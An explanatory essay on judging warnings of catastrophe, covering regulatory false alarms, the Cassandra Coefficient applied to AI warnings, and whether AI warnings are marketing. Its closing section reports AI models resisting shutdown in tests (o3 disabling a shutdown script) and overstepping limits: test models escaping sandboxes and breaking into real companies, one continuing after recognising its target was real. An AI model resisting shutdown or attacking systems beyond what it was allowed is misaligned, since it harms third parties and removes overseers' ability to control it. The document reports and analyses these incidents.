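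Even so, people disagree about how well governments responded. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, from the environmental policy institute IGSD, describes an immediate global response, but the European Environment Agency put the same chemicals among its missed warnings. Both views are defensible. The United States acted within four years, before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer, but the treaty took 13 years, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Whether people consider a warning heeded depends partly on how quickly they think governments should have moved.

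### The search for false alarms

Researchers looked harder for false alarms because the agency had failed to find one in 2001. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They listed 88 cases that someone had called unnecessary regulation, most of them from four works on health and environmental scares. Two of the three researchers later described the study in the agency's second volume.

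Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they borrowed from the UN's climate panel. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but a decision to study the danger further did not. For each case the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then for national reviews, and only then at individual studies. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

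| Category | Cases | Why a case belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence showed a hazard and people or nature exposed to it | Acid rain, which critics called harmless but which damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States |
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Someone raised the alarm, but regulators took no measures | The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
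| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | Nuclear power, where critics discussed accidents and neglected waste and cost |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Removing one danger could create another | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | The case met both conditions | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight |

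The swine flu case began in January 1976, when soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19. It also fitted three theories scientists then held: that large epidemics came every 11 years, that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and that a new strain always caused a major epidemic. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely, but the vaccination programme went ahead.

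The government suspended the vaccination programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then there had been 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. Swine flu did not come back anywhere that winter. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on the lawsuits. Like the virologist who raised the alarm, Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable at the time.

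In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not seem to apply to humans. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. A WHO review in 1981 found that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture expected a corn disease to return in 1971, so it had farmers plant more corn. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

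Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. They also find few parallels between the four false alarms, which suggests that false alarms may be hard to recognise in advance. In the saccharin case, regulators could not have known that the result applied only to rats.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and his colleagues had called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. He said they had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. They had also taken the assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dioxin risk was real. Cox argued that such criteria can make a nonexistent risk look real,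 which could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

The published list gives Cox some support. The risks it counts as real include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American regulators class as generally safe, and homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood said to cause hardening of the arteries. The homocysteine claim is doubtful because large trials have lowered people's levels without preventing heart attacks. But most of the 28 real risks are much more solid. Strict criteria would not remove air pollution, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), global warming or lung cancer from other people's smoke. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, though they stand by their main findings.

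Later evidence has weakened some of the undecided warnings and supported others. A WHO-commissioned review published in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Scientists now accept the link between "mad cow disease" and its human form, which the list also marks as undecided. The human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

The rate of false alarms among the 88 cases ranges from 5% to 63%, depending on how one counts. Dividing the four false alarms by all 88 cases gives 5%. Leaving out the undecided cases and the three smaller categories leaves 28 real risks and four false alarms, a rate of 12.5%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the rate to 35%, though some of those dangers were probably real. Counting every undecided case as false too raises it to 63%. None of these figures is a base rate for warnings, because the researchers began with cases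 that critics had already picked out as exaggerated. The list therefore leaves out warnings that everybody accepted at once, as well as those that everybody laughed at and forgot.

Counting only the alarms that regulators acted on makes sense for a study of overregulation, but it leaves out the most common kind of false alarm, the kind that officials rightly ignore. It also leaves out alarms that do harm without leading to regulation. For example, the false alarm about the MMR vaccine lowered vaccination rates in Britain even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

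### Famine and new technologies

Hansen and Tickner's search, which covered health and environmental regulation, did not find one of the most famous failed warnings of the twentieth century. In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed a few million people, in countries including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, while the world's death rate kept falling. Ehrlich also doubted that India could feed itself by 1971, if ever. Between 1965 and 1971 India's wheat harvest roughly doubled as farmers planted high-yielding varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. Borlaug had started that work in the 1940s, so the book did not prompt it.

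In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, defended it and argued that it had been too optimistic about the future. They may turn out to be right about the environment, but the opening forecast gave a number and a decade, and both were wrong. Ehrlich projected population growth forward but assumed that farming would improve much more slowly than it did. A forecast about AI can go wrong in the same way if it projects the growth of capabilities but assumes no progress in safety research or law. It can also go wrong if it assumes that safety research and law will catch up because farming did.

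Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is a reason to doubt that false alarms generally do mainly economic harm, although Hansen and Tickner found this in their four cases. Ehrlich backed a proposal to stop sending food to countries judged beyond saving, and the men who proposed it put India in that group. Cutting off the food would have starved people shortly before the harvests improved. Fear of overpopulation, which was widespread and did not depend on Ehrlich, also motivated India's 1976–77 campaign, in which officials sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure.

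*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a recurring pattern of alarm about new media. One of its examples is a 1941 study in which Mary Preston, an American doctor, reported that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Later generations worried about television, then video games, then smartphones. In Orben's account, each cycle has four stages. A new technology spreads and people become alarmed; politicians ask scientists to investigate; the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from the last one; and before they have an answer, the public has moved on to the next technology.

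Critics of AI warnings sometimes cite this history as a list of false alarms. But Orben's complaint is that research is too slow, and a field that never finishes its research can't show that the earlier technologies were harmless. The list is also selective. People remember the fear of radio because it now looks silly. Cars went on to kill millions, so people don't call early complaints about their danger a panic.

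### What AI should be compared with

An estimate of whether a warning is true can depend more on which past warnings it is compared with than on any new evidence. Suppose someone believes 5% of comparable warnings come true, then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. Their estimate should rise to about 17%. Someone who started at 50% and found the same evidence should end up at 80%. The two could disagree for years without either having reasoned badly.

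Chatbots are a mass-market product, as radio and television were, and many of the worries about them are old ones, such as dependence, laziness, isolation and bad influences on the young. The comparison is therefore a reasonable place to start when judging the warning about harm to individual users, and it favours waiting for good studies over trusting alarming stories. But chatbots respond and adapt to the person using them, which radio never did. The comparison is much weaker for catastrophic risks. The people alarmed about radio were mostly parents, teachers and doctors, whereas many of those alarmed about AI build it, and some senior AI engineers put the chance that it will kill everyone above 10%.

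AI also resembles asbestos and other toxic products in that the companies that sell it profit from its use, other people bear much of the harm, and outsiders depend on the companies for evidence. The comparison is a reason to take early reports from users and junior staff seriously, as officials failed to do with Deane's. It best fits unfair automated decisions and harm to users, because those harms build up slowly among people who have little power to object. It fits loss of control less well, because Deane could point to injured workers in 1898, while people who warn of extinction have no casualties to point to. The missed warnings that became famous are also the ones that proved true, so a high rate of accurate warnings in this group would partly reflect how people chose the cases.

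Weapons differ from both, because nobody doubts that they are dangerous. The uncertainty is about who will get them and whether they will use them. Warnings about this have a mixed record. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American atomic bomb project, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But in 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries restricted them, and nobody has exploded one in war since 1945. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. Treaties probably helped prevent these outcomes, so the low rate of disaster is not a reason to do without precautions.

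Weapons are the natural comparison for the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, and governments already treat AI as a strategic asset. But making a nuclear bomb takes rare materials that inspectors can track, while people can copy a model's files, and a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. The record on nuclear weapons therefore looks too reassuring as a guide to AI, though defenders can use the same models.

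Loss of control fits none of these groups well, because asbestos, radios and bombs do not act on their own. Living things that people release are a slightly closer comparison. When Australia brought in cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles in its sugar cane, the entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that they might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The government briefly stopped releasing them, then started again, and the toads have been spreading ever since. By the biologist Mark Williamson's rule of thumb, about one in ten introduced species that escape into the wild becomes established, and about one in ten of the established ones becomes a pest, though the rate varies widely between groups of species. The resulting rate of 1% doesn't carry over to AI systems in any simple way, though it would be alarming if it did, since companies run so many of them. Toads breed without anyone's help,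 which today's AI systems can't do reliably. People who warn about superintelligence also expect it to plan ways around anyone trying to remove it, which toads don't do.

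## How to tell a credible warning before the event

Nobody has a usable estimate of how often warnings prove right, so people have to judge a new one by examining the warning itself and the person giving it. The best-known method comes from *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, the American government's counterterrorism chief before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, who also worked at the White House National Security Council. Clarke and Eddy noticed that investigators of a disaster often found an expert who had predicted it and been ignored by officials. They studied seven such cases, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernie Madoff's investment fraud, and built a checklist called the Cassandra Coefficient from the features the cases shared.

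### The Cassandra Coefficient

The checklist has 24 factors in four groups: the warning, the decision-makers who would have to act on it, the person giving it, and the critics who reject it.

Most of the factors about the warning are reasons people find a danger hard to take seriously. One is "initial occurrence syndrome", the assumption that what has never happened never will. Clarke told the video site Big Think that people giggle when he asks them about an asteroid destroying a city, partly because they have watched Bruce Willis blow up an asteroid in a film.

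The factors about decision-makers explain why people who could act on a warning don't. The warning may upset their plans, or they may not understand it. Harry Markopolos, the analyst who recognized Madoff's fraud, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) six times with formulas and charts, but the lawyers there could not follow them. Decision-makers may also "satisfice", which here means doing something that falls short of solving the problem.

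Clarke thinks the person giving the warning matters most. He and Eddy found that their Cassandras were recognised experts who worked from data, felt a personal duty to speak, and had typically never predicted a disaster before. Many were anxious people who became strident when nobody listened, which put others off.

Clarke asks whether a warning's critics dispute the data or just dismiss the warning. James Hansen, the former NASA climate scientist, predicts that the seas will rise much faster than the UN's climate panel expects. Other experts told Clarke that Hansen was making leaps of faith, but none said that his data were wrong. Hansen replied that to satisfy them he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly. Clarke calls the critics' reluctance to draw a conclusion from incomplete data "scientific reticence", and treats it as a sign that people may be ignoring a correct warning.

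No formula combines the 24 factors, and the blog post *Cassandra Syndrome framework* calls the coefficient "a technique, not really a coefficient". According to The Washington Times (2017), an analyst judges how strongly each factor applies and then scores each of the four groups as high, medium, low or absent. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that Clarke and Eddy deliberately rely on the analyst's subjective judgement.

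It is also unclear what a high score means. Clarke and Eddy say it suggests that a person's warning is likely to be accurate but at risk of being ignored. Freedenberg's *Warnings*, a review of the book, describes the coefficient as the risk that decision-makers will ignore a prediction, while an IBM article describes it as the likelihood that the predicted event will happen. If a single score rises with either quantity, readers can't tell from it which one is high.

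### What the book concluded about AI

The book's chapter on AI is about Eliezer Yudkowsky. He told Clarke and Eddy that a superintelligence could copy itself to servers around the world, take over whatever was connected to the internet and build its own machines, with no interest in human welfare. They present his fears sympathetically, and in a commentary for the news site GeekWire they describe waiting to see what happens as a form of satisficing.

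Clarke's *Warnings* does not conclude that Yudkowsky is right. Its introduction declines to endorse any present-day prediction, and its commentary raises the question of whether he is a modern Cassandra without answering it. Each chapter on a current warning, including the one on AI, has a grid that rates the four groups low, moderate or high. A Goodreads reviewer called Miles admired the checklist but complained that the book barely explains these ratings.

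The AI chapter also contains an error that matters to the scoring. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years. Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, replied in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* that fewer than half did, and that the book may have confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI.

### Two warnings scored

The table applies the 24 factors to Yudkowsky's warning about loss of control and to computer scientist Timnit Gebru's warning about unfair automated decisions. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' software for telling a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. According to *Would 'artificial superintelligence' lead to the end of life on Earth?*, an opinion piece reposted on The NewsTalkers, Gebru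 warned that errors like these could lead to discrimination against women and people of colour.

"High" means the factor clearly applies, which raises the score. The ratings are judgements, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to make one.

| Group | Factor | Loss of control (Yudkowsky) | Unfair decisions (Gebru) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Response availability: could people do something about it? | Medium: a slower pace and outside checks might help, but nobody knows how to align superintelligence | High: owners can test a system, correct it or switch it off |
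| Warning | Initial occurrence syndrome: has it never happened before? | High | Low: people made biased decisions long before AI |
| Warning | Erroneous consensus: do experts wrongly agree that the risk is low? | Low: experts disagree openly | Low: few experts deny the bias |
| Warning | Magnitude overload: is it too big to take in? | High | Medium: each case is small, but there are many systems |
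| Warning | Outlandishness: does it sound like science fiction? | High | Low |
| Warning | Invisible obvious: do people miss it because it is too obvious? | Unclear | Medium: people often assume that software is neutral |
| Decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility: is it unclear whose job it is? | High: companies and governments point to one another | High: a system's seller and its user can blame each other |
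| Decision-makers | Agenda inertia: would acting upset existing plans? | High: growth, and the race with China | Medium: automation saves money |
| Decision-makers | Complexity mismatch: is it too technical for them? | High | Medium: error rates are fairly easy to explain |
| Decision-makers | Ideological response rejection: do they object to the remedy on principle? | High: many oppose regulation | High: many oppose regulation, and people disagree about fairness |
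| Decision-makers | Profiles in cowardice: do they fear looking foolish? | Unclear | Unclear |
| Decision-makers | Satisficing: have they acted, but too weakly? | High: an accord that no court can enforce | High: Europe passed rules and then postponed them |
| Decision-makers | Inability to discern the unusual: do they fail to pick out serious warnings? | Medium: AI warnings of very different quality compete | Unclear |
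| Person | Proven technical expert | Medium: decades of study, but no record of building leading systems | High |
| Person | Off-putting personality | High: reviewers call his writing condescending | Unclear |
| Person | Data-driven | Low: his case is mostly theoretical | High: she measured error rates |
| Person | Orthogonal thinker: does the person approach the subject from an unusual angle? | High | Medium |
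| Person | Questioner: does the person doubt accepted views? | High | High |
| Person | Sense of personal responsibility | High: he has made it his life's work | High: she founded her own research institute after leaving Google |
| Person | High anxiety | Unclear | Unclear |
| Critics | Scientific reticence: do they want more complete evidence? | High | Low: researchers can collect it now |
| Critics | Personal or professional investment: do they have a stake? | High: some run or invest in AI companies | High: some sell the systems |
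| Critics | Non-expert rejection: do people without expertise dismiss it? | High: President Trump called the fear a hoax | Medium |
| Critics | "Now is not the time" fallacy: do they want to deal with it later? | High | Medium |

The warning about loss of control gets 16 high ratings and the warning about unfair decisions gets nine, although Gebru measured the problem she warned about and Yudkowsky mostly reasoned about his. Twelve of the 16 high ratings are for the strangeness of the danger or for other people's motives and reactions, none of which makes superintelligence more likely to kill anyone.

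A more respected messenger would hardly change this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, as proof that top scientists now take AI safety seriously. Russell wrote the leading AI textbook, so he would score higher than Yudkowsky on expertise. But he would probably score lower on off-putting personality, and the two would roughly cancel out.

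### Does the method work?

McCluskey tested the coefficient on the Madoff fraud, one of the book's successes. Ten of the 24 factors supported taking the warning seriously, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. He scored the factors in four groups, rating the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, Markopolos high and the critics low. He concluded that the method would have led him to give the case "somewhat low priority". He admits that Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored some factors differently. He also disputed their claim that the case was too complex for the regulator, arguing that many finance experts distrusted Madoff and could have suggested simple ways to catch some of his lies.

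McCluskey began applying the criteria to other warnings, such as those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and the "dangers of dihydrogen monoxide", a long-running joke that uses a chemical name to make water sound poisonous. He answered each with "a firm 'maybe'". He may have been partly joking, but it is a problem if the criteria can't rule out a false warning about water.

Two experts can also score the same warning very differently. On the trade site Control Global, Joe Weiss compared his scores with those of Dale Peterson, another specialist in the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run pipelines and power stations. They agreed on four of the 17 factors. Weiss scored the other 13 higher, including one that Peterson was reluctant to rate. On four of those 13, Peterson's score was low and Weiss's was high or very high. *Warnings* presents Weiss as the field's Cassandra,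 so he was in effect scoring his own warning. Anyone can give a high score to a warning they believe in, though one comparison can't show how often this happens.

The deeper problem is that Clarke and Eddy picked past warnings that had already come true and looked for what these had in common. A feature is evidence that a warning is correct only if it is more common among correct warnings than among false ones, and finding that out requires studying both. The book touches on failed warnings such as *The Population Bomb*, but it doesn't use them as controls. A reader commenting on *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, made the related point that anyone could write a blog for every major city in the world predicting an economic crash there, and a few of the blogs would be right.

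Studying only the warnings that proved correct can make rejection by critics look like a sign that a warning is right. Suppose that 5 warnings in 100 are correct, and that critics reject 80% of the correct ones and 95% of the false ones. They then reject four correct warnings and about 90 false ones, so a rejected warning has about a 4% chance of being correct, slightly less than the 5% it had before. Someone who studied only the five correct warnings would see that critics rejected four of them, but not that they also rejected about 90 false ones.

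Cranks can do well on some of Clarke and Eddy's criteria. One Goodreads reviewer of *Warnings* called herself a possible Cassandra because she believed that radiation from "smart" electricity meters would wreak havoc on humanity, though she said she had no data or published papers to support this. Clarke and Eddy would mark her down for the lack of evidence, but she would score well on the outlandishness of her warning, her sense of personal responsibility and the attitude of her critics.

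The AI warnings show the same problem. In January 2017 scientists advising the Pentagon reported that fears of AI did "not align with the most rapidly advancing current research directions" (quoted in Slashdot's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*). Under the coefficient, that report counted in Yudkowsky's favour as a possible erroneous consensus. The leading companies have since made human-level AI their stated aim, so the advisers' main reason no longer holds, and many more experts now share his concern. He therefore scores lower on that factor than he did when fewer experts agreed with him.

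Clarke also puts the burden of proof on the listener. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he says that a true Cassandra gives the data to other experts and asks them to prove it wrong, and that people who can't disprove a warning should keep watching. That is sensible when watching takes few resources. But a warning about a future machine is harder to disprove than one about a levee, which engineers can inspect.

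The checklist is still a useful account of why officials ignore correct warnings, and most of the decision-maker factors fit what companies and governments have done about AI. Peterson valued thinking through the factors rather than the score. To test whether the checklist can also identify correct warnings, researchers would have to score many true and false warnings without knowing how they turned out.

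### Better criteria

**A stated mechanism.** A warning is easier to check if it explains how the harm would happen. When Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, they described the chemical reactions that would destroy ozone, which other scientists could test years before anyone saw a hole. In 2008 a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could check his mechanism too, and they answered that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

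Warnings about loss of control rest on a mechanism in which systems trained to pursue goals learn the wrong ones, seek power and become too capable for people to stop. Researchers can study each step. But the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theory illustrated by parables, with little evidence. They have a commercial interest, but their objection should still be judged on its merits. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher without that interest, says in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer finds the classic argument for catastrophe very compelling but still considers AI safety a high priority. Some steps in the mechanism are therefore disputed, whereas the mechanism behind unfair decisions is hardly disputed, since a system trained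 mostly on one group's faces will make more mistakes with another's.

**A checkable prediction with a date.** Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew. That may well be honest, but it means no particular year can count against him. He is far more definite about the outcome. Kraus (2025) recounts that in 2022 he called survival "unattainable" in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. One commenter in MetaFilter's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of being unable to update their beliefs, and a forecast without a date rarely forces them to.

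Clarke, by contrast, told his MIT audience that the seas could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. They have risen a little over 10 centimetres since 1993, so this would take an enormous acceleration, and people will be able to check the forecast by the 2070s. A date lets people compare forecasters over time and discourages careless ones, though it doesn't make a warning more likely to be true, as Ehrlich's failed famine predictions showed. People who can't date a catastrophe can still make dated predictions about earlier steps, for example by saying which dangerous behaviour they expect from models within two years and what they would conclude if it did not appear. Gebru's claim was about products already on sale, so anyone with a suitable set of photographs could check it.

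**Independent sources.** Ten people who reach the same conclusion from different evidence make a warning much more credible than ten who read the same book. In the earlier example, one piece of evidence raised an estimate from 5% to 17%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise it to 46%, but another person repeating the first piece would add nothing. Availability cascades grow partly because people who know little about a subject adopt the opinions of others they assume know more, as Effectiviology's *The Availability Cascade* explains.

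The loss-of-control warning is weakened by a lack of independent judgment, because a large part of the field learned the argument from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* observes that most people defer somewhat to those they respect when forming a view of the risk, so 1,300 signatures are weaker evidence than 1,300 independent judgments would be. Evidence from experiments and incidents is more independent, since METR and the companies can observe what models do without accepting anyone's theory.

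**Personal sacrifice.** Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares. Such a sacrifice is strong evidence that a speaker is sincere, but weak evidence that they are right. Some of Harold Camping's followers, for example, gave up their jobs or savings before the Judgment Day he had wrongly predicted.

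The Madoff warning does better on these criteria than on the coefficient. Markopolos named a mechanism, paying old investors with new investors' money, and the regulator could have checked whether Madoff's trades had taken place. Other experts had formed similar suspicions. In the 1976 swine flu case, scientists had a mechanism and a date, but independent evidence from the British volunteers pointed the other way. These examples, like Clarke and Eddy's, are flawed because they were chosen after the outcomes were known. The four criteria are preferable because each is plausibly connected with truth, but nobody has shown how well they work in practice.

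### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In June 2026 an expert at Trinity College Dublin dismissed an Anthropic warning about AI escaping human control as a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*). On this view, talk of danger attracts customers and investors. In 2019 OpenAI won wide press coverage by withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse, then released it nine months later. Amodei spent much of autumn 2026 warning of catastrophe, and during that time Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors.

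Others suspect that the companies want regulation that would hurt their competitors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models, which anyone can download and run. Strict licensing would be a heavy burden on the people who make those models. In May 2023 Altman did ask the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences as a barrier to rivals would have kept asking for them, so the reversal is evidence against Ng's theory. It also suggests that Altman's original request did not commit him to anything.

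Gebru's case is stronger evidence that companies use warnings selectively as marketing. She left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Either way, Google, which sells language models, lost a prominent researcher over a paper about their present faults, while executives at other companies have built public reputations by warning how powerful the models will become. Companies may well be more willing to accept warnings that make their products look powerful.

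Many of the people who warn about AI catastrophe had little to gain from promoting AI companies. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares there had vested. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Resigning can bring fame and new jobs, so it doesn't prove that a person is disinterested, but it is an unlikely way to promote a former employer's product.

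Russell is an academic, as was Stephen Hawking, but academics have interests too. Russell's research centre started in 2016 with about $5.5 million from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which had already decided that the risk from AI was serious. Such funding might bias scientists towards alarm, but it gives them no reason to want AI companies to prosper.

The fear of AI is also older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and changed his mind about the danger well before either company existed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute posted Hawking's answers to the public about the dangers of AI two months before OpenAI launched (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). The companies therefore can't have invented the warning to sell their products, though they may have found it useful. Transformer's *Book Review* describes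 Yudkowsky's warnings about the power of AI as "intoxicating" to some listeners, including the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

The charge still gives good reason to discount what companies say in their own favour. A chief executive's statement that the next model could be dangerous is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and may help sales. Admissions that hurt the company are stronger evidence, such as Hubinger's remark that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The same discount applies to people who call the risk negligible while investing in AI. Sceptics who cite the profit motive seldom mention that far more money depends on continuing to develop AI than on warning about it. The Listener notes that Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet have all invested heavily in the technology, and doubts that anyone would write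 off that much shareholder value.

The charge is more useful for judging the rules a company proposes than for judging whether the danger is real. Licensing can shut out smaller rivals, but a company can also benefit from weak rules that head off stronger ones. The unenforceable September accord therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as a licensing requirement.

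## Which AI warnings have come true, failed or stayed untested

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to check. The fairest way is to establish who gave each warning and when, decide from its wording what would confirm it, and only then look at what happened. The order matters because, with hindsight, anyone can match a vague warning to some later event.

A warning is confirmed if what it described has happened outside a staged demonstration, and partly confirmed if only some of it has happened or it came much later than stated. It has failed if its deadline or occasion passed without the harm. It is pending if it still has time left, and untested if its conditions have not arisen. These warnings are well known, so the share that came true is not a base rate for AI warnings in general, as was also the case with the past alarms about other dangers.

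### Resisting shutdown and breaking into other machines

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and would "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win them. This was an early version of the argument that Thorstad criticises, that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Omohundro didn't say when this would happen. A system that did these things in pursuit of another goal, without anyone telling it to, would confirm the warning.

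Omohundro's example of a chess machine that resists being switched off was wrong if taken literally. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and none has tried to stop people from switching it off. But chess programs know nothing beyond the board, and Omohundro meant systems that can reason about their own situation. Language models were the first widely used systems that could do this to any degree. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would soon shut the computer down. o3 disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. When they left that instruction out, it disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs.

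Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the behaviour vanished once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. They concluded that the model had been unsure what its instructions meant and was not trying to preserve itself. That is a fair reading, but it weakens Omohundro's prediction less than it seems to, because he expected machines to block a shutdown in order to finish their task, not because they feared dying.

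On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test environment onto the internet and then broken into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Veiga reports that the models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI was still testing internally. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "significant security incident".

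Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, and on 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. According to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents had found their own way out, whereas Anthropic's models were connected to the internet because of a mistake involving a testing partner, the security firm Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access. Their task was to find hidden information in simulated networks, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

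The three models responded differently to signs that something was wrong. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs it collected passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the company was probably real but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real machines before the site hosting it took it down about an hour later. A third model, which Anthropic did not intend to release, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

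Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, told Reuters at the time that he suspected other leading companies had undetected or undisclosed incidents of their own. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. That month Anthropic also found a fourth incident of its own, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records of model activity, that found nothing else as serious. It also mentions an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported from its own work with Mythos 5.

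Both companies' tests ran with some guardrails switched off. Anthropic's models lacked the protections against hacking in its released products, as is normal when testing what a model can do. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how often customers' models do such things. But the missing guardrails do little to weaken Omohundro's warning, which was about systems run without special precautions.

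The models' motives are harder to settle. Anthropic said that none of its models had tried to escape or pursued goals of its own, and called the incidents an operational failure. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that it could have been handled better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why one of them kept going after it had recognised that the company was probably real.

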